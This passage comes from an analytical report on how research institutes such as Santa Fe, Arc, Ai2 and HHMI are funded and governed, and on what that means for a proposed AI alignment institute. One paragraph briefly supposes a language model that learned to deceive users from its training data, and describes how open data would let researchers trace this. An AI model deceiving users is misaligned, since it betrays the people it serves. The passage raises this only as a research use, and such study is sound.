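Net assets at the end of 2024 included buildings, so not all of them were invested. Even if they had been, a 5% payout would provide $4.2 million, a quarter of the year's spending.

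Contributions to the institute vary widely from year to year. It received about $200 million from 2013 to 2024, half of it in 2021 and 2024. Accounting may explain some of this variation, since charities often record a pledge in full when the donor makes it. But the institute's spending rose by about 60% between 2020 and 2024, and contributions in 2022 and 2023 covered only about half of its spending in those years. An institute that hires people after one very large gift needs another before the money runs out.

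Companies and government agencies can also pay to join a network that gives them access to the institute's meetings and researchers. Income from programmes and services, which would normally include these fees, was $1.2 million in 2024, or 7% of spending. Foundations have sometimes funded the institute's general operations. The MacArthur Foundation gave $1.2 million over three years from 2002, but only a two-year grant of $300,000 in 2013.

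Several of the largest donors have also helped govern the institute. Ian McKinnon, who now chairs the board, gave $3 million with his wife Sonnet for core science, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Sonnet and Ian McKinnon are generous and long-time supporters of SFI science*. Another trustee, Bill Gurley, paid for a new hall for larger meetings, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI opens new lecture hall at Miller Campus* (2025). Although the institute has several donors, they could share an opinion about what it should study.

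### Santa Fe's disputed influence

The institute's clearest success is the spread of its model. There were more than 60 complexity institutes around the world by 2012, according to Li Vigni, though not all of them followed Santa Fe's example. Researchers at the Max Planck institute for complex systems in Dresden often don't know of Santa Fe's influence or dismiss it. The links to centres in Lyon and Barcelona are better documented, as their directors had been external professors at Santa Fe. More than 1,000 students also attended Santa Fe's summer schools between 1988 and 2010. The model was cheap to copy, since a new centre needed little more than offices and computers.

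The institute's popularity does not show that its science was good. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan published a critical article in *Scientific American* that quoted people who knew the institute well. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute, complained of "tremendous hype". Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president soon afterwards, thought many of the accusations unfair but told Dillon she understood why journalists grew frustrated with vague answers. The institute began to favour postdoctoral applicants who proposed to do experiments or collect data elsewhere.

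Santa Fe researchers helped develop and spread tools that other fields use, such as network theory and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules. The early ambition was a general theory of complex systems, but no such theory has been accepted. Li Vigni, in *Complexity sciences*, describes the field as a "scientific platform", a meeting point where specialists pursue shared or parallel projects. This seems a fair description of what the institute did best. Working this way also makes the institute's own contribution hard to measure, because a visitor may publish the resulting paper years later from a university that paid for most of the work.

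Li Vigni's *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* makes a more political criticism, arguing that the institute's theories promote a capitalist view of the economy and that its fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity. Citicorp's role gives this some support, since the bank's question became the subject of an early research programme. This shows that the bank influenced the choice of topic, but not that it influenced the results.

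### Eight years at Arc

Arc started with $650 million in promised donations, the kind of money that Santa Fe's founders had failed to raise. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, founded it in 2021 with the scientists Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu. Its donors included Collison and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

The money pays core investigators' full salaries and laboratory costs for their eight-year terms, so they do not have to apply for grants. Arc had nine core investigators by autumn 2025, according to Arc Institute (2025). If each cost as much as an HHMI investigator, about $1.3 million a year, supporting all nine for eight years would cost $93 million, a seventh of the founding donations. That leaves plenty for buildings, shared facilities and a second term.

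Science fellows and university professors also lead laboratories in Arc's building. The three fellows in 2025 had five years of full funding to start small groups straight after their doctorates. Two professors with smaller Arc awards brought the total to 14 laboratories.

Most researchers Arc funds stay at their universities. Innovation investigators keep their labs and posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They receive $200,000 a year for five years, can renew, and may use Arc's facilities, according to the Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*. Other faculty can win a one-time gift of $100,000 to start a project. Of the 24 researchers Arc welcomed in autumn 2025, only two opened labs in its building. Arc will spend a total of $8.5 million on the other 22, less than HHMI spends on one investigator's seven-year term.

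Arc's technology centres are the main reason for it to have a building. Their staff develop and run methods such as genome engineering and large-scale measurement of cells, so investigators do not each have to buy the machines and hire people to operate them. Arc resembles Janelia in this respect, but its scientists can keep university appointments.

Arc is too young for anyone to know how it treats investigators whose research goes badly, since its first eight-year terms will end in 2029 at the earliest. Konermann and Hsu are core investigators as well as founders, so Arc will need a convincing way to review the people who run it.

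### What Arc has produced so far

Arc's best-known work is Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text. Arc released Evo 2 in 2025 with Nvidia and university partners. The model can help predict which mutations are harmful and can generate new DNA sequences. Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The working viruses are stronger evidence of success than a citation count, because the designs could easily have failed.

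Arc is also trying to build a "virtual cell", an AI model that predicts how a real cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. It released its first virtual cell model, State, in 2025 and set up a public competition in which other groups could test their own models on the same data. Such a model will be useful to biologists if its predictions hold for kinds of cells it was not trained on, and it will take more experiments to establish whether they do.

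Evo is a good example of what a research group can do with large computers and a biology laboratory close together. It provides little evidence about the effect of eight-year terms, since it appeared within four years of Arc's launch. Arc also doesn't deserve all the credit, because Nvidia and the universities supplied people and resources.

### What universities provide and what they can ask for

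| | Santa Fe Institute | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Universities pay the external faculty | Arc pays core investigators; other award holders keep university posts |
| Students | Summer schools and a few visiting doctoral students | Doctoral students from three universities can work in Arc's laboratories |
| Academic standing | Eminent visitors and advisers | Joint professorships |
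| Main weakness | Little of each person's time | Two institutions' rules and interests |

Santa Fe saves a great deal on salaries by relying on external professors. Its filings show that resident professors such as Cris Moore and Melanie Mitchell earn around $200,000 a year. Paying 100 external professors at that rate would cost $20 million, more than the institute's budget. But if each came for three weeks a year, their combined time would equal that of only about six full-time researchers. The institute gets ideas from many more researchers than it could afford to employ, but it cannot require visitors to finish any work.

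Visitors also have some freedom that employees lack. Maynard Smith could dismiss artificial life in public without risking a salary. Outside members of an alignment institute could likewise say openly that its favourite method is weak. However, they would still depend on their own universities for promotion, and a department that dislikes interdisciplinary work can discourage it, as Crutchfield found at Berkeley.

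Arc gets more of its investigators' time, but sharing them requires more negotiation. It has searched for a core investigator jointly with Stanford's bioengineering department, which wanted an associate or full professor. Candidates for such a position have to satisfy both institutions. Joint appointments help reassure good scientists that a new institute is serious, and they solve the problem Gell-Mann described, because an investigator doesn't have to give up a university career. But requiring a department's approval may exclude people whose work no department wants, including some of the more unusual alignment researchers.

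Arc's doctoral students must also follow university rules, because they are still enrolled at a university, which awards their degrees. *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* (Gadye, 2023) reported that the UCSF professor Hani Goodarzi would move to Arc, and the university presented the move as a gain for its own faculty. Arc and the university can both publicize the same discoveries, but money is harder to share, so an investigator with two affiliations needs an agreement, before the work starts, on who owns inventions, data and software.

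In alignment research, that agreement would also have to cover a developer's conditions for access to unreleased models, such as approving everyone who uses them and seeing papers before publication. The university may have rules against secret research, or a valuable partnership with the same developer. The institute could reduce these conflicts by employing the researchers itself and getting the university and the developer to agree in writing not to block safety findings, though a developer might refuse access on those terms.

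### Meetings for theory, machines for experiments

Alignment theorists could benefit from an institute like Santa Fe because their questions draw on several subjects, including computer science, economics and philosophy. An institute built around visiting researchers can bring the field's rival camps together without having to hire one of them. It can also start quickly. Santa Fe held its first workshop about five months after incorporation. A funder that expects rapid AI progress could pay for a programme the size of Santa Fe's in 1987, at about $2 million a year in today's money, and expand it or stop it without dismissing many people.

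Theorists who mostly meet each other may produce ideas that nobody tests. In the 1990s, Santa Fe responded to this risk by favouring young researchers who also worked with experimentalists elsewhere, an approach that would suit alignment too. An alignment institute could pair a visiting theorist with a group that trains models, and pay for the experiment as well as the visit.

An institute with Santa Fe's usual budget could not run many such experiments itself. Santa Fe spent at most $250,000 a year on technology in 2019 and 2020, about 2% of its budget, according to Li Vigni. Anthropic budgets $180,000 a year for each fellow's computing. Short visits are also awkward for research on unreleased models, since each visitor would need security checks and time to learn the software.

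An Arc-like institute would handle this work better. Permanent engineers could maintain the computers, hold the access to developers' models and run approved tests for outside professors. Ten investigators on HHMI-sized budgets would cost about $13 million a year. A technology centre of 15 people would add $4.8 million, at the $320,000 per person that Flatiron once planned for. The total of nearly $18 million is close to what Santa Fe spends now, but guaranteeing it for eight years would take about $142 million. Recruiting would also be slow. Arc took four years to reach nine core investigators, even though its funding was promised from the start.

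## The Allen Institute for AI after its founder's death

Arc's founders still help to run it, but Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen died in October 2018, four years after founding the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Allen's estate, and later a foundation created on his instructions, kept funding Ai2, and the institute's budget grew. Reports emerged in early 2026 that the foundation was replacing Ai2's yearly budget with proposal-based funding. By May, at least ten people had left for Microsoft, including the chief executive and the core of the team that built Ai2's language models.

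### Who paid, and what Ai2 owned

Allen first funded Ai2 through his company, Vulcan. Ai2 had its own legal entity, but the entity held no more than about $105,000 at the end of any year for which ProPublica's *Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* gives figures. The entity spent $1.8 million in 2020, and its tax form, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (2021), lists its address as care of Vulcan. Vulcan presumably employed most of the staff and paid the larger bills directly.

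A second charity with the same name has handled Ai2's main budget since at least 2021. The figures below come from that charity's tax filings, in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*.

| $ million | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 103.0 | 97.3 | 15.9 |
| 2023 | 110.5 | 110.9 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 203.7 | 145.4 | 81.5 |

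Ai2 is therefore not an endowed institute. Contributions made up at least 99% of its income every year, and its net assets at the end of 2023 would have covered about two months of spending. The 2021 figures imply that it began that year with less than $1 million, so it had no endowment from earlier years either. Intellispect's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2022 filing, lists no assets with donor restrictions, the category where a permanent endowment gift would normally appear.

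Most of the 2024 surplus went into physical assets rather than a reserve. Ai2's land, buildings and equipment rose from $3.5 million to $63.5 million during the year, according to a copy of its tax return on Siviq, a nonprofit data site. Ai2 ended the year with $31 million in cash, enough for about eleven weeks of spending. Its only other investments were stakes worth $3.8 million in entities connected with its start-up incubator.

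The apparent doubling of the budget from 2021 to 2022 may be partly an accounting effect. Several senior staff received far more pay from the charity in 2022 than in 2021, possibly because they moved onto its payroll partway through 2021. The growth of almost 50% from 2022 to 2024 is harder to attribute to accounting, and Allen's successors funded the institute generously for years after he died.

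Ai2's legal status also changed. It filed the standard charity return for 2022 and the private foundation return for 2023 and 2024, and it marked itself as an operating foundation on the 2024 return. The likely reason for the change is its dependence on one dominant backer.

That backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), which has $3.1 billion, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. FFST dates from 2022 but launched publicly in August 2025, and plans to give at least $500 million over four years to bioscience, the environment and AI. Halverson reports in *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants* that FFST's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, said it would support early and risky ideas and that its strategy would include work up to ten years out. FFST is also the main supporter of the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience organization.

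The payout rule for private foundations requires FFST to distribute roughly $155 million a year, but none of this has to go to Ai2. Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams and other assets go to philanthropy, but nothing published about his instructions guarantees Ai2 a share.

The three funders were also less independent of one another than they appear. Allen's sister Jody leads the estate, chairs FFST's board and sits on Ai2's board. When FFST took over from the estate, Ai2 had to persuade a new grant-making staff without gaining a second independent backer.

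### What Ai2 built

Ai2's best-known early product is Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers. More recently, the institute has become better known for three families of AI models. OLMo is a series of language models, Molmo handles images as well as text, and the Tülu models are other developers' language models that Ai2 has trained further to follow instructions. The largest version, Tülu 3 405B, rivalled models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on several tests in early 2025, according to an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday.

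Many companies release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run it. For its OLMo models, Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and the testing tools. Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, told the Associated Press that a model is open source only if people have "access to every part of the puzzle". He thought companies kept their training data private partly because the data were valuable. If he was right, companies are unlikely to provide fully open models, so somebody else has to pay for them.

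The institute's OLMo models are useful for alignment research. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learned to deceive users from particular documents in its training data. Outsiders normally cannot see a commercial model's training data, but with OLMo the researcher can search for those documents, remove some and train a new version, without asking a developer for permission or letting it review the results. OLMo is much weaker than the best commercial models, though, so a finding about it may not hold for them.

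Ai2 has always worked on more than open models. In 2024, four of its nine project teams worked on environmental problems, such as climate modelling and wildlife protection. The institute published 230 papers that year, 108 of them from the language team that contributed to OLMo.

Ai2 received its first large commitment of outside money in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and the chip company Nvidia agreed to provide $152 million over five years for open AI models trained on scientific literature and data. GeekWire reported that $75 million would come from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, partly in Nvidia's own hardware. Most of the support was for computing. Even if all of it went to Ai2 and none to the four universities also taking part, it would average about $30 million a year, a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024.

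### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff of roughly 200 that Farhadi was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, said he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest AI models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf told GeekWire it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, also left.

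Less than two weeks later GeekWire reported that both were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, formed the previous November to develop advanced AI models, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led the work on Molmo. GeekWire also reported a second reason for the departures. According to people with knowledge of the situation, FFST was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with a proposal-based process, which they expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models.

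This replaced core funding with project funding. FFST can approve a proposal for wildlife protection work and reject one for OLMo. Ai2 can still study whatever it likes, but it has to find another funder for anything FFST turns down.

FFST did not announce such a change. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that FFST was still developing its wider strategy. Hilf also said Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes. These statements are consistent with the report of a new process, because a funder can change which projects it pays for without changing the mission.

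Ai2's mission is broad enough to allow a shift towards applied work. In its 2022 tax return, the institute described its purpose as contributing to humanity through AI research and engineering. In the 2024 return, it added developing applications that help people and preserve the environment. Recent job advertisements, such as the one for *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, describe the mission as building AI "that solves the world's biggest problems". Farhadi had used similar words in 2025 while arguing for open models. The wording of the mission is therefore a poor guide to whether Ai2 has drifted from its founding purpose. The split of its budget between open models and applications would be a better guide, but neither Ai2 nor FFST has published it.

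By May at least ten people were known to have left Ai2 for Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. The six new names included Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". The ten were about 5% of the staff, but they included much of the group that had experience training large models from scratch, and such a group takes years to assemble.

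FFST's leader, Stuart, also left that month, on May 8, nine months after the foundation's public launch. Neither she nor the foundation gave a reason, GeekWire reported, and two of its executives took over temporarily. Stuart had promised patience and a willingness to take risks, but she left before the foundation had finished writing its long-term strategy. A grantee that had relied on her assurances would have had to start again with a successor.

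### Ai2 at the end of 2026

Peter Clark, who has been at Ai2 since it began, became interim chief executive in March, a role he had also filled in 2022 and 2023. In May he was still in the post while the board searched for a permanent chief executive. Hilf wanted somebody with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a commitment to open science, and admitted that this combination was rare. Ai2's list of news from August to November includes no announcement of a permanent successor.

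Ai2 has continued its work on open models. In October it released new software for training large language models, and on November 30 it began a week of fully open releases. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes one of them, a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Tülu 3 405B. The comparison is loose, because the two systems do different jobs and Ai2 has always built small models too. The first major model from the NSF and Nvidia project will be a better test. Ai2 originally expected it about 18 months after the August 2025 announcement, in early 2027.

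Other projects combine Ai2's models with applied science. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a position adapting a model such as OLMo to brain-cell data with scientists at the Allen Institute. Work like this could satisfy a funder that wants practical results while preserving some of Ai2's expertise in language models.

The newest outside money is for a specific product. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits to extend one of Google's weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change. The grant runs for three years, according to Ai2, so the cash comes to about $1.7 million a year. An earlier grant of $1.8 million over two years paid for a test of AI mathematics tutors, according to the Gates Foundation's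 *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Ai2 is looking for more partners and describes a "reinvigorated partnerships function" in its job advertisement. But the Google grant and the NSF and Nvidia project together provide at most about $32 million a year, equal to 22% of Ai2's spending in 2024. Although they make Ai2 less dependent on FFST for its survival, both are for defined work, so they don't give its scientists much more freedom to choose their research.

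### Why the model builders left

The evidence that FFST's plans contributed to the departures comes mainly from unnamed people, though GeekWire later reported the new funding process as fact. The timing also fits, since Farhadi began discussing his departure with Hilf around September 2025, a month after FFST's public launch. Those who left had mostly built models, which FFST reportedly wanted less of. The Allen Institute, the other large organisation that depends on FFST, has also moved towards applications, with a $400 million programme to develop gene therapies for brain diseases. GeekWire's *Fund for Science and Technology* describes it as the first time that institute has made treating disease its goal. This may reflect a shared preference among Allen's successors, but the Allen Institute could equally have reached the decision without them.

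Hilf's explanation on the record was the cost of computing, and Ai2's tax returns support it. Its three largest computing suppliers charged it about $13 million in 2022, and its four largest charged about $30 million in 2024. An unknown share of the $60 million increase in physical assets was also computers. Ai2's entire budget was still tiny beside the billions that companies were spending. Rising costs would have worried any funder, and FFST may have turned towards applied work because of them, so the cost of computing and the funder's change of mind are hard to separate as explanations.

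Costs explain only part of what happened. Farhadi already knew that companies could outspend Ai2 when he took the job in 2023, and the institute had just secured its largest outside contribution to computing. FFST had not simply run short of money either. GeekWire reported in May that the estate was selling the Portland Trail Blazers for about $4.25 billion and that the Seattle Seahawks might bring more than $9 billion, with FFST expected to oversee a large part of the proceeds. Allen's successors could probably have afforded to keep Ai2's old budget, though they could not have matched Microsoft's.

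Pay is the least documented explanation. Ai2's pay was not low for a charity. Farhadi received $2.1 million and Lebrecht $890,000 in 2024, and Hajishirzi received $633,000 in 2023. Microsoft has not disclosed what it offered them, and people who change jobs for money rarely say so. The pay gap between companies and nonprofits had existed for years, so it better explains why Microsoft could recruit the group than why the group left when it did.

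Colleagues may also have followed their leaders. Several had worked together for years, and Farhadi and Lebrecht had already moved together from an Ai2 spin-off to Apple and then back to Ai2. Once the chief executive and the head of OLMo had left, staying would have looked less attractive to their team, regardless of what FFST did.

The pattern of departures is consistent with either FFST's preferences or pay and computing as the main cause. Model builders left first, as we would expect if FFST's preferences drove people away. But Microsoft was hiring model builders, so the same people would have left if pay or computing had been the main cause. Secure outside funding did not keep everyone at Ai2. Noah Smith, who leads the NSF and Nvidia project, stayed, but Hajishirzi, another of its lead researchers, went to Microsoft.

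Most plausibly, computing costs and company pay made Ai2's model builders easy to recruit, and doubts about future funding gave them a reason to leave in 2026. A narrower but firmer conclusion is that Ai2, with a $145 million budget and no capital, had to accept its funder's new process, whether or not that process caused the departures. Other institutes have fared differently after their founders died. It is impossible to know whether Allen, had he lived, would have kept paying for large open models, since living patrons also change their minds.

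### What owning the money would have changed

If Allen's estate had endowed Ai2 at its 2021 level of spending, the gift would have been:

$43.6 million / 5% payout rate = $872 million

At the 2024 level it would have been:

$145.4 million / 5% = $2.9 billion

The second figure is 94% of FFST's reported $3.1 billion. Endowing Ai2 at its recent size would have left almost nothing for bioscience or the environment, so the estate had an understandable reason to keep the capital in one foundation and divide the income.

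An endowment fixed in 2021 would have protected Ai2 from FFST's new process and left it freer to choose its research, but it would also have kept the institute small. Yearly payments from the estate allowed Ai2 to raise its spending to $145 million just as language models became important and expensive. An $872 million endowment could have paid for perhaps a third of that in 2024, depending on its investments, so Ai2 would have been less able to afford the research its model builders wanted to do.

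No realistic endowment would have let Ai2 match the companies' spending. Even if it had owned all of FFST's $3.1 billion, a 5% payout would have provided $155 million a year, barely more than it spent in 2024. Spending the whole sum over five years would have provided about $620 million a year before investment returns, still well below what the largest companies spend. An institute that aims to train models as large as theirs is therefore a poor candidate for an endowment, which is much more likely to cover the costs of one that studies such models or builds smaller ones for others to examine.

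Ownership would also have moved the decision from FFST to Ai2's board, but the board might have made the same one. Hilf's board was already asking whether large models were a good use of philanthropic money, and the chair of FFST was a member. An endowed institute with the patron's family on its board can change direction much like one that depends on its funder. If a patron wants the scientists to be able to disagree with the family, most of the trustees need to come from outside it.

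A smaller endowment could have given Ai2 time to look for other funders. In 2024 its salaries and benefits cost about $75 million. An endowment of $500 million, paying out $25 million a year, would have covered a third of that. Ai2 could then have promised some of its model builders continued employment during the search, though Microsoft might still have outbid it. The estate could also have signed a contract to give two years' notice before reducing core funding, which would have cost it nothing extra until it wanted to withdraw.

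An alignment institute that spends $30 million a year, with a similar share going to staff, would need an endowment of about $100 million to cover a third of its payroll, compared with $600 million to cover its whole budget. It would still have to raise most of its money every year. But if a patron's successors lost interest in alignment, or came to dislike its findings, the institute could keep a core of its researchers at work while it looked for new backers.

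## What happened to other institutes when the founder died

Howard Hughes left no plan for who would run the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), yet it became one of the richest research organizations in the world. Paul Allen directed much of his fortune to philanthropy, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) came to depend on another foundation's decisions. The outcomes differed largely because HHMI already owned an aircraft company when Hughes died. Turning that company into an endowment for science took another nine years of lawsuits and tax disputes.

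### How HHMI got its endowment

Hughes created HHMI while trying to save a defence business. In 1953 senior staff at the Hughes Tool Company were threatening to resign because Hughes would not make important decisions or let them do so. The secretary of the US Air Force gave him 90 days to sort out the company, according to Brinkley's 1986 New York Times article *The Richest*. On the last day, December 17, Hughes turned the electronics division into a new company, Hughes Aircraft. He gave all its stock to HHMI, a new medical charity with himself as the only trustee.

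HHMI contributed little to medicine at first. It started with an $18 million debt, and for ten years most of what it earned from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes's tool company. It spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year. In 1955 the IRS refused to recognize it as a charity, calling the arrangement "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income", according to CAFE's *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People*. The IRS reversed its decision in 1957, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000 interest-free to the brother of Vice President Richard Nixon. Brinkley notes the timing but offers no proof of a connection.

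Hughes showed little interest in the research, which a medical advisory board ran without him. In the late 1960s he tried to make HHMI cover his tool company's losses. He also schemed to move the institute to Las Vegas if the government would stop testing nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert.

Hughes's advisers worried for years that he had named no successor. In 1968 one of them, the lawyer Raymond Cook, wrote bylaws that let the institute's executive committee choose new trustees if Hughes failed to. Cook sat on that committee. Brown (1984) recounts in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* that Hughes was furious when he found out, had the bylaws revoked and forced Cook to resign. Another set of bylaws in 1971 contained a similar sentence. By then Hughes lived in isolation and dealt with his executives through a few aides, mostly by word of mouth, so nobody could show whether he had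 approved it.

Hughes died in April 1976 without a valid will. Two years later Delaware's attorney general asked a court to name a new trustee. Shortly afterwards the executive committee relied on the disputed sentence to abolish the post of trustee and take control, and the attorney general asked the court to overturn that too. In January 1984 the judge, Grover Brown, ruled that Hughes had never adopted the sentence, so the court would have to name the trustees. Brown said that picking a single successor would take the wisdom of Solomon, and decided to appoint several trustees instead.

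The attorney general's office and the institute each chose half of the new board. The court appointed eight trustees for life, according to HHMI. They included Hanna Gray, president of the University of Chicago, and Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the NIH, who also became HHMI's president.

A year later the trustees concluded that they had a legal duty to diversify, because HHMI's whole income came from one defence contractor. The IRS was also arguing that HHMI did too little research to deserve its tax status, and the IRS's case would eventually have forced a sale anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). General Motors outbid Ford and Boeing, paying about $2.7 billion in cash and $2.5 billion in stock. HHMI's spending on research rose from $18 million in 1981 to more than $180 million in 1986. The 1986 figure is almost exactly 3.5% of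 the $5.2 billion sale price, and 3.5% is the minimum spending rate for a medical research organization.

### A better institute than its founder ran

The new HHMI kept the charitable purpose in its 1953 charter, "the promotion of human knowledge within the field of the basic sciences", mainly through medical research and education, but nearly everything else changed. Yale's medical school had hosted an HHMI laboratory for nine years, and many of the faculty resented its secrecy and privileges. Fredrickson had to go there in 1985 to persuade them that the institute had reformed. HHMI began to choose scientists through rigorous searches instead of personal recommendations. Under Gray, who chaired the trustees from 1997 to 2010, it opened Janelia and widened the pool of candidates for investigator posts.

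This complicates the idea of donor intent, meaning what the giver wanted the money to do. The trustees followed the purpose Hughes had put in writing, which he had largely ignored. If they had run HHMI as he did, they would have served science badly.

The court's share of the credit is harder to judge. HHMI had already tripled its spending between 1981 and 1983, partly because its officers hoped to impress the judge, and Fredrickson was advising it before the ruling. The two remaining members of the old committee had also said that, even if they won, they would add four outsiders, including Fredrickson and Irving Shapiro, a former chairman of DuPont. A victory for the committee might have led to a similar board. But the committee made that offer during the lawsuit and might not have made it otherwise.

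HHMI's ownership of Hughes Aircraft's stock had a clearer effect. Hughes's relatives and several states fought over the rest of his fortune, but the company was not part of his estate, so HHMI could wait eight years for a new board without losing its capital.

### The Simons Foundation's planned succession

Jim Simons prepared for his death far more carefully than Hughes. David Spergel said in *There Are Two Possible Futures for American Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Simons had effectively been the foundation's chief scientist and made the main decisions about research directions. In 2021 Simons and his wife Marilyn handed daily leadership to Spergel, the astrophysicist who had led one of Flatiron's centres. They explained in *Announcing the Launch of Simons Foundation 2.0* (Simons and Simons, 2021) that they wanted a scientist in charge and would stay on as co-chairs of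 the board. Spergel had been in the job for almost three years when Simons died in May 2024.

The founders also put their wishes in writing. In *My Guiding Principles*, Simons (2020) wrote that, under the bylaws, the foundation is meant to last forever and to focus almost entirely on research in mathematics and science. The couple instructed the trustees to always include leading mathematicians and scientists on the board, according to the Simons Foundation's *Annual Report 2024 Edition* (2025). By October 2026, ten of the 15 trustees were scientists or mathematicians, judging by the list in a Simons Foundation announcement (2026). Marilyn Simons still chairs the board, and Nat Simons, the couple's son, has joined it since the 2024 report.

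So far the foundation shows little sign of drift. In the same report Spergel criticized political pressure to concentrate research money on a few fields such as AI, and promised to keep supporting a much broader range. The foundation then devoted its 2026 science summit to AI. According to its *At the Simons Science Summit, Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026), Spergel said there that Jim Simons would have welcomed the subject. Simons probably would have, given how much he liked computation. But nobody can check such a claim, so successors can use it to justify almost any new direction.

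The promise of permanence also depends on money the foundation did not yet have at the end of 2024. It had net assets of $3.72 billion and expenses that year of $362 million, almost 10% of the total. A 5% payout would have provided only $186 million. The Simons Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2024 records no gifts, so all the year's income came from investments and rent. To sustain that spending at 5%, the foundation would need:

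$362 million / 5% = $7.2 billion

The foundation was therefore about $3.5 billion short. Simons's fortune was estimated at more than $30 billion when he died, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Jim Simons Gave Billions for Basic Science*, so a bequest of about an eighth of it would close the gap. Without new money, the foundation will have to spend less or eventually close.

The succession has gone smoothly so far, but only two and a half years have passed, a co-founder is still in charge, and Jim Simons chose the president. The trustees will face a harder test when they have to replace both leaders.

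### A distinguished institute without an endowment

The Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a private centre for mathematics and theoretical physics near Paris, shows that excellent research does not guarantee secure funding. The businessman Léon Motchane founded it in 1958 and died in 1990. Eight of the 13 mathematicians who have held permanent posts there won the Fields Medal, yet the institute struggled to cover its operating costs in the 1990s.

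Jim and Marilyn Simons gave $25 million between 1999 and 2020 and pledged another $25 million in 2021. They then offered to match up to $10 million in gifts to a US endowment, which reached $20 million in December 2024. At a 5% payout, that provides $1 million a year, enough to fund a few researchers but not the whole institute. A separate European endowment, funded by the 2021 pledge, pays for one permanent professor and a junior post.

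IHES kept its purpose through all this, perhaps because its new patrons, the Simons family, already loved mathematics. It had replaced its founder's support with theirs, and had begun to build an endowment only decades after it opened. An institute whose work appealed to them less might have had to change its research or close.

### How the law fixes a gift's purpose

A research charity's purpose comes mainly from its founding charter, and a donor can add narrower conditions to a particular gift through a will or a written agreement. In the United States, these conditions normally bind the charity if it accepts the money, but a donor's conversations and informal letters usually do not. Bylaws are more binding than informal statements but less binding than gift conditions, because a board can often amend them unless they require someone else's consent.

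The strength of a charity's purpose depends on who can enforce it. The administrator of Hughes's estate joined the attorney general's lawsuit over HHMI, and the court removed him from the case. Marvel (1979), in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, held that only the attorney general could sue to enforce the purposes of such a charity. Heirs might be numerous, indifferent or angry at the institution that received their relative's money, and a charity could face endless lawsuits if they could all sue. Some states have since given living donors more power to sue, but this helps little after a patron dies.

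Attorneys general have many other duties and rarely specialize in science. The deputy who took over the HHMI case in 1983 was 30 years old and had spent much of his career in the sex crimes division. He could see that HHMI had no lawful trustee. An official like him would find it much harder to decide whether an alignment institute had betrayed its purpose by moving from running safety tests to building commercial AI tools.

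Under a doctrine called cy pres, a court can replace a charity's purpose with a new one close to the original. Traditionally the charity had to show that the original purpose had become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Most states now also allow a change when following a restriction would be wasteful.

Judges do not usually let a charity change the terms of a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other charitable causes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and the gift grew to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent usefully in Marin. A new foundation took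 over the fund, and part of the income helped to create what is now the Buck Institute for Research on Aging. Buck had never planned a research institute, but the charitable purposes of her gift were broad enough to include one.

### What Robertson v. Princeton showed

The best-known American dispute over a restricted gift concerned $35 million that Marie Robertson, an heir to a grocery fortune, gave in 1961. The money was to help Princeton University prepare graduate students for government careers, especially in international affairs. It went into a separate foundation, for which Princeton chose four trustees and the family chose three.

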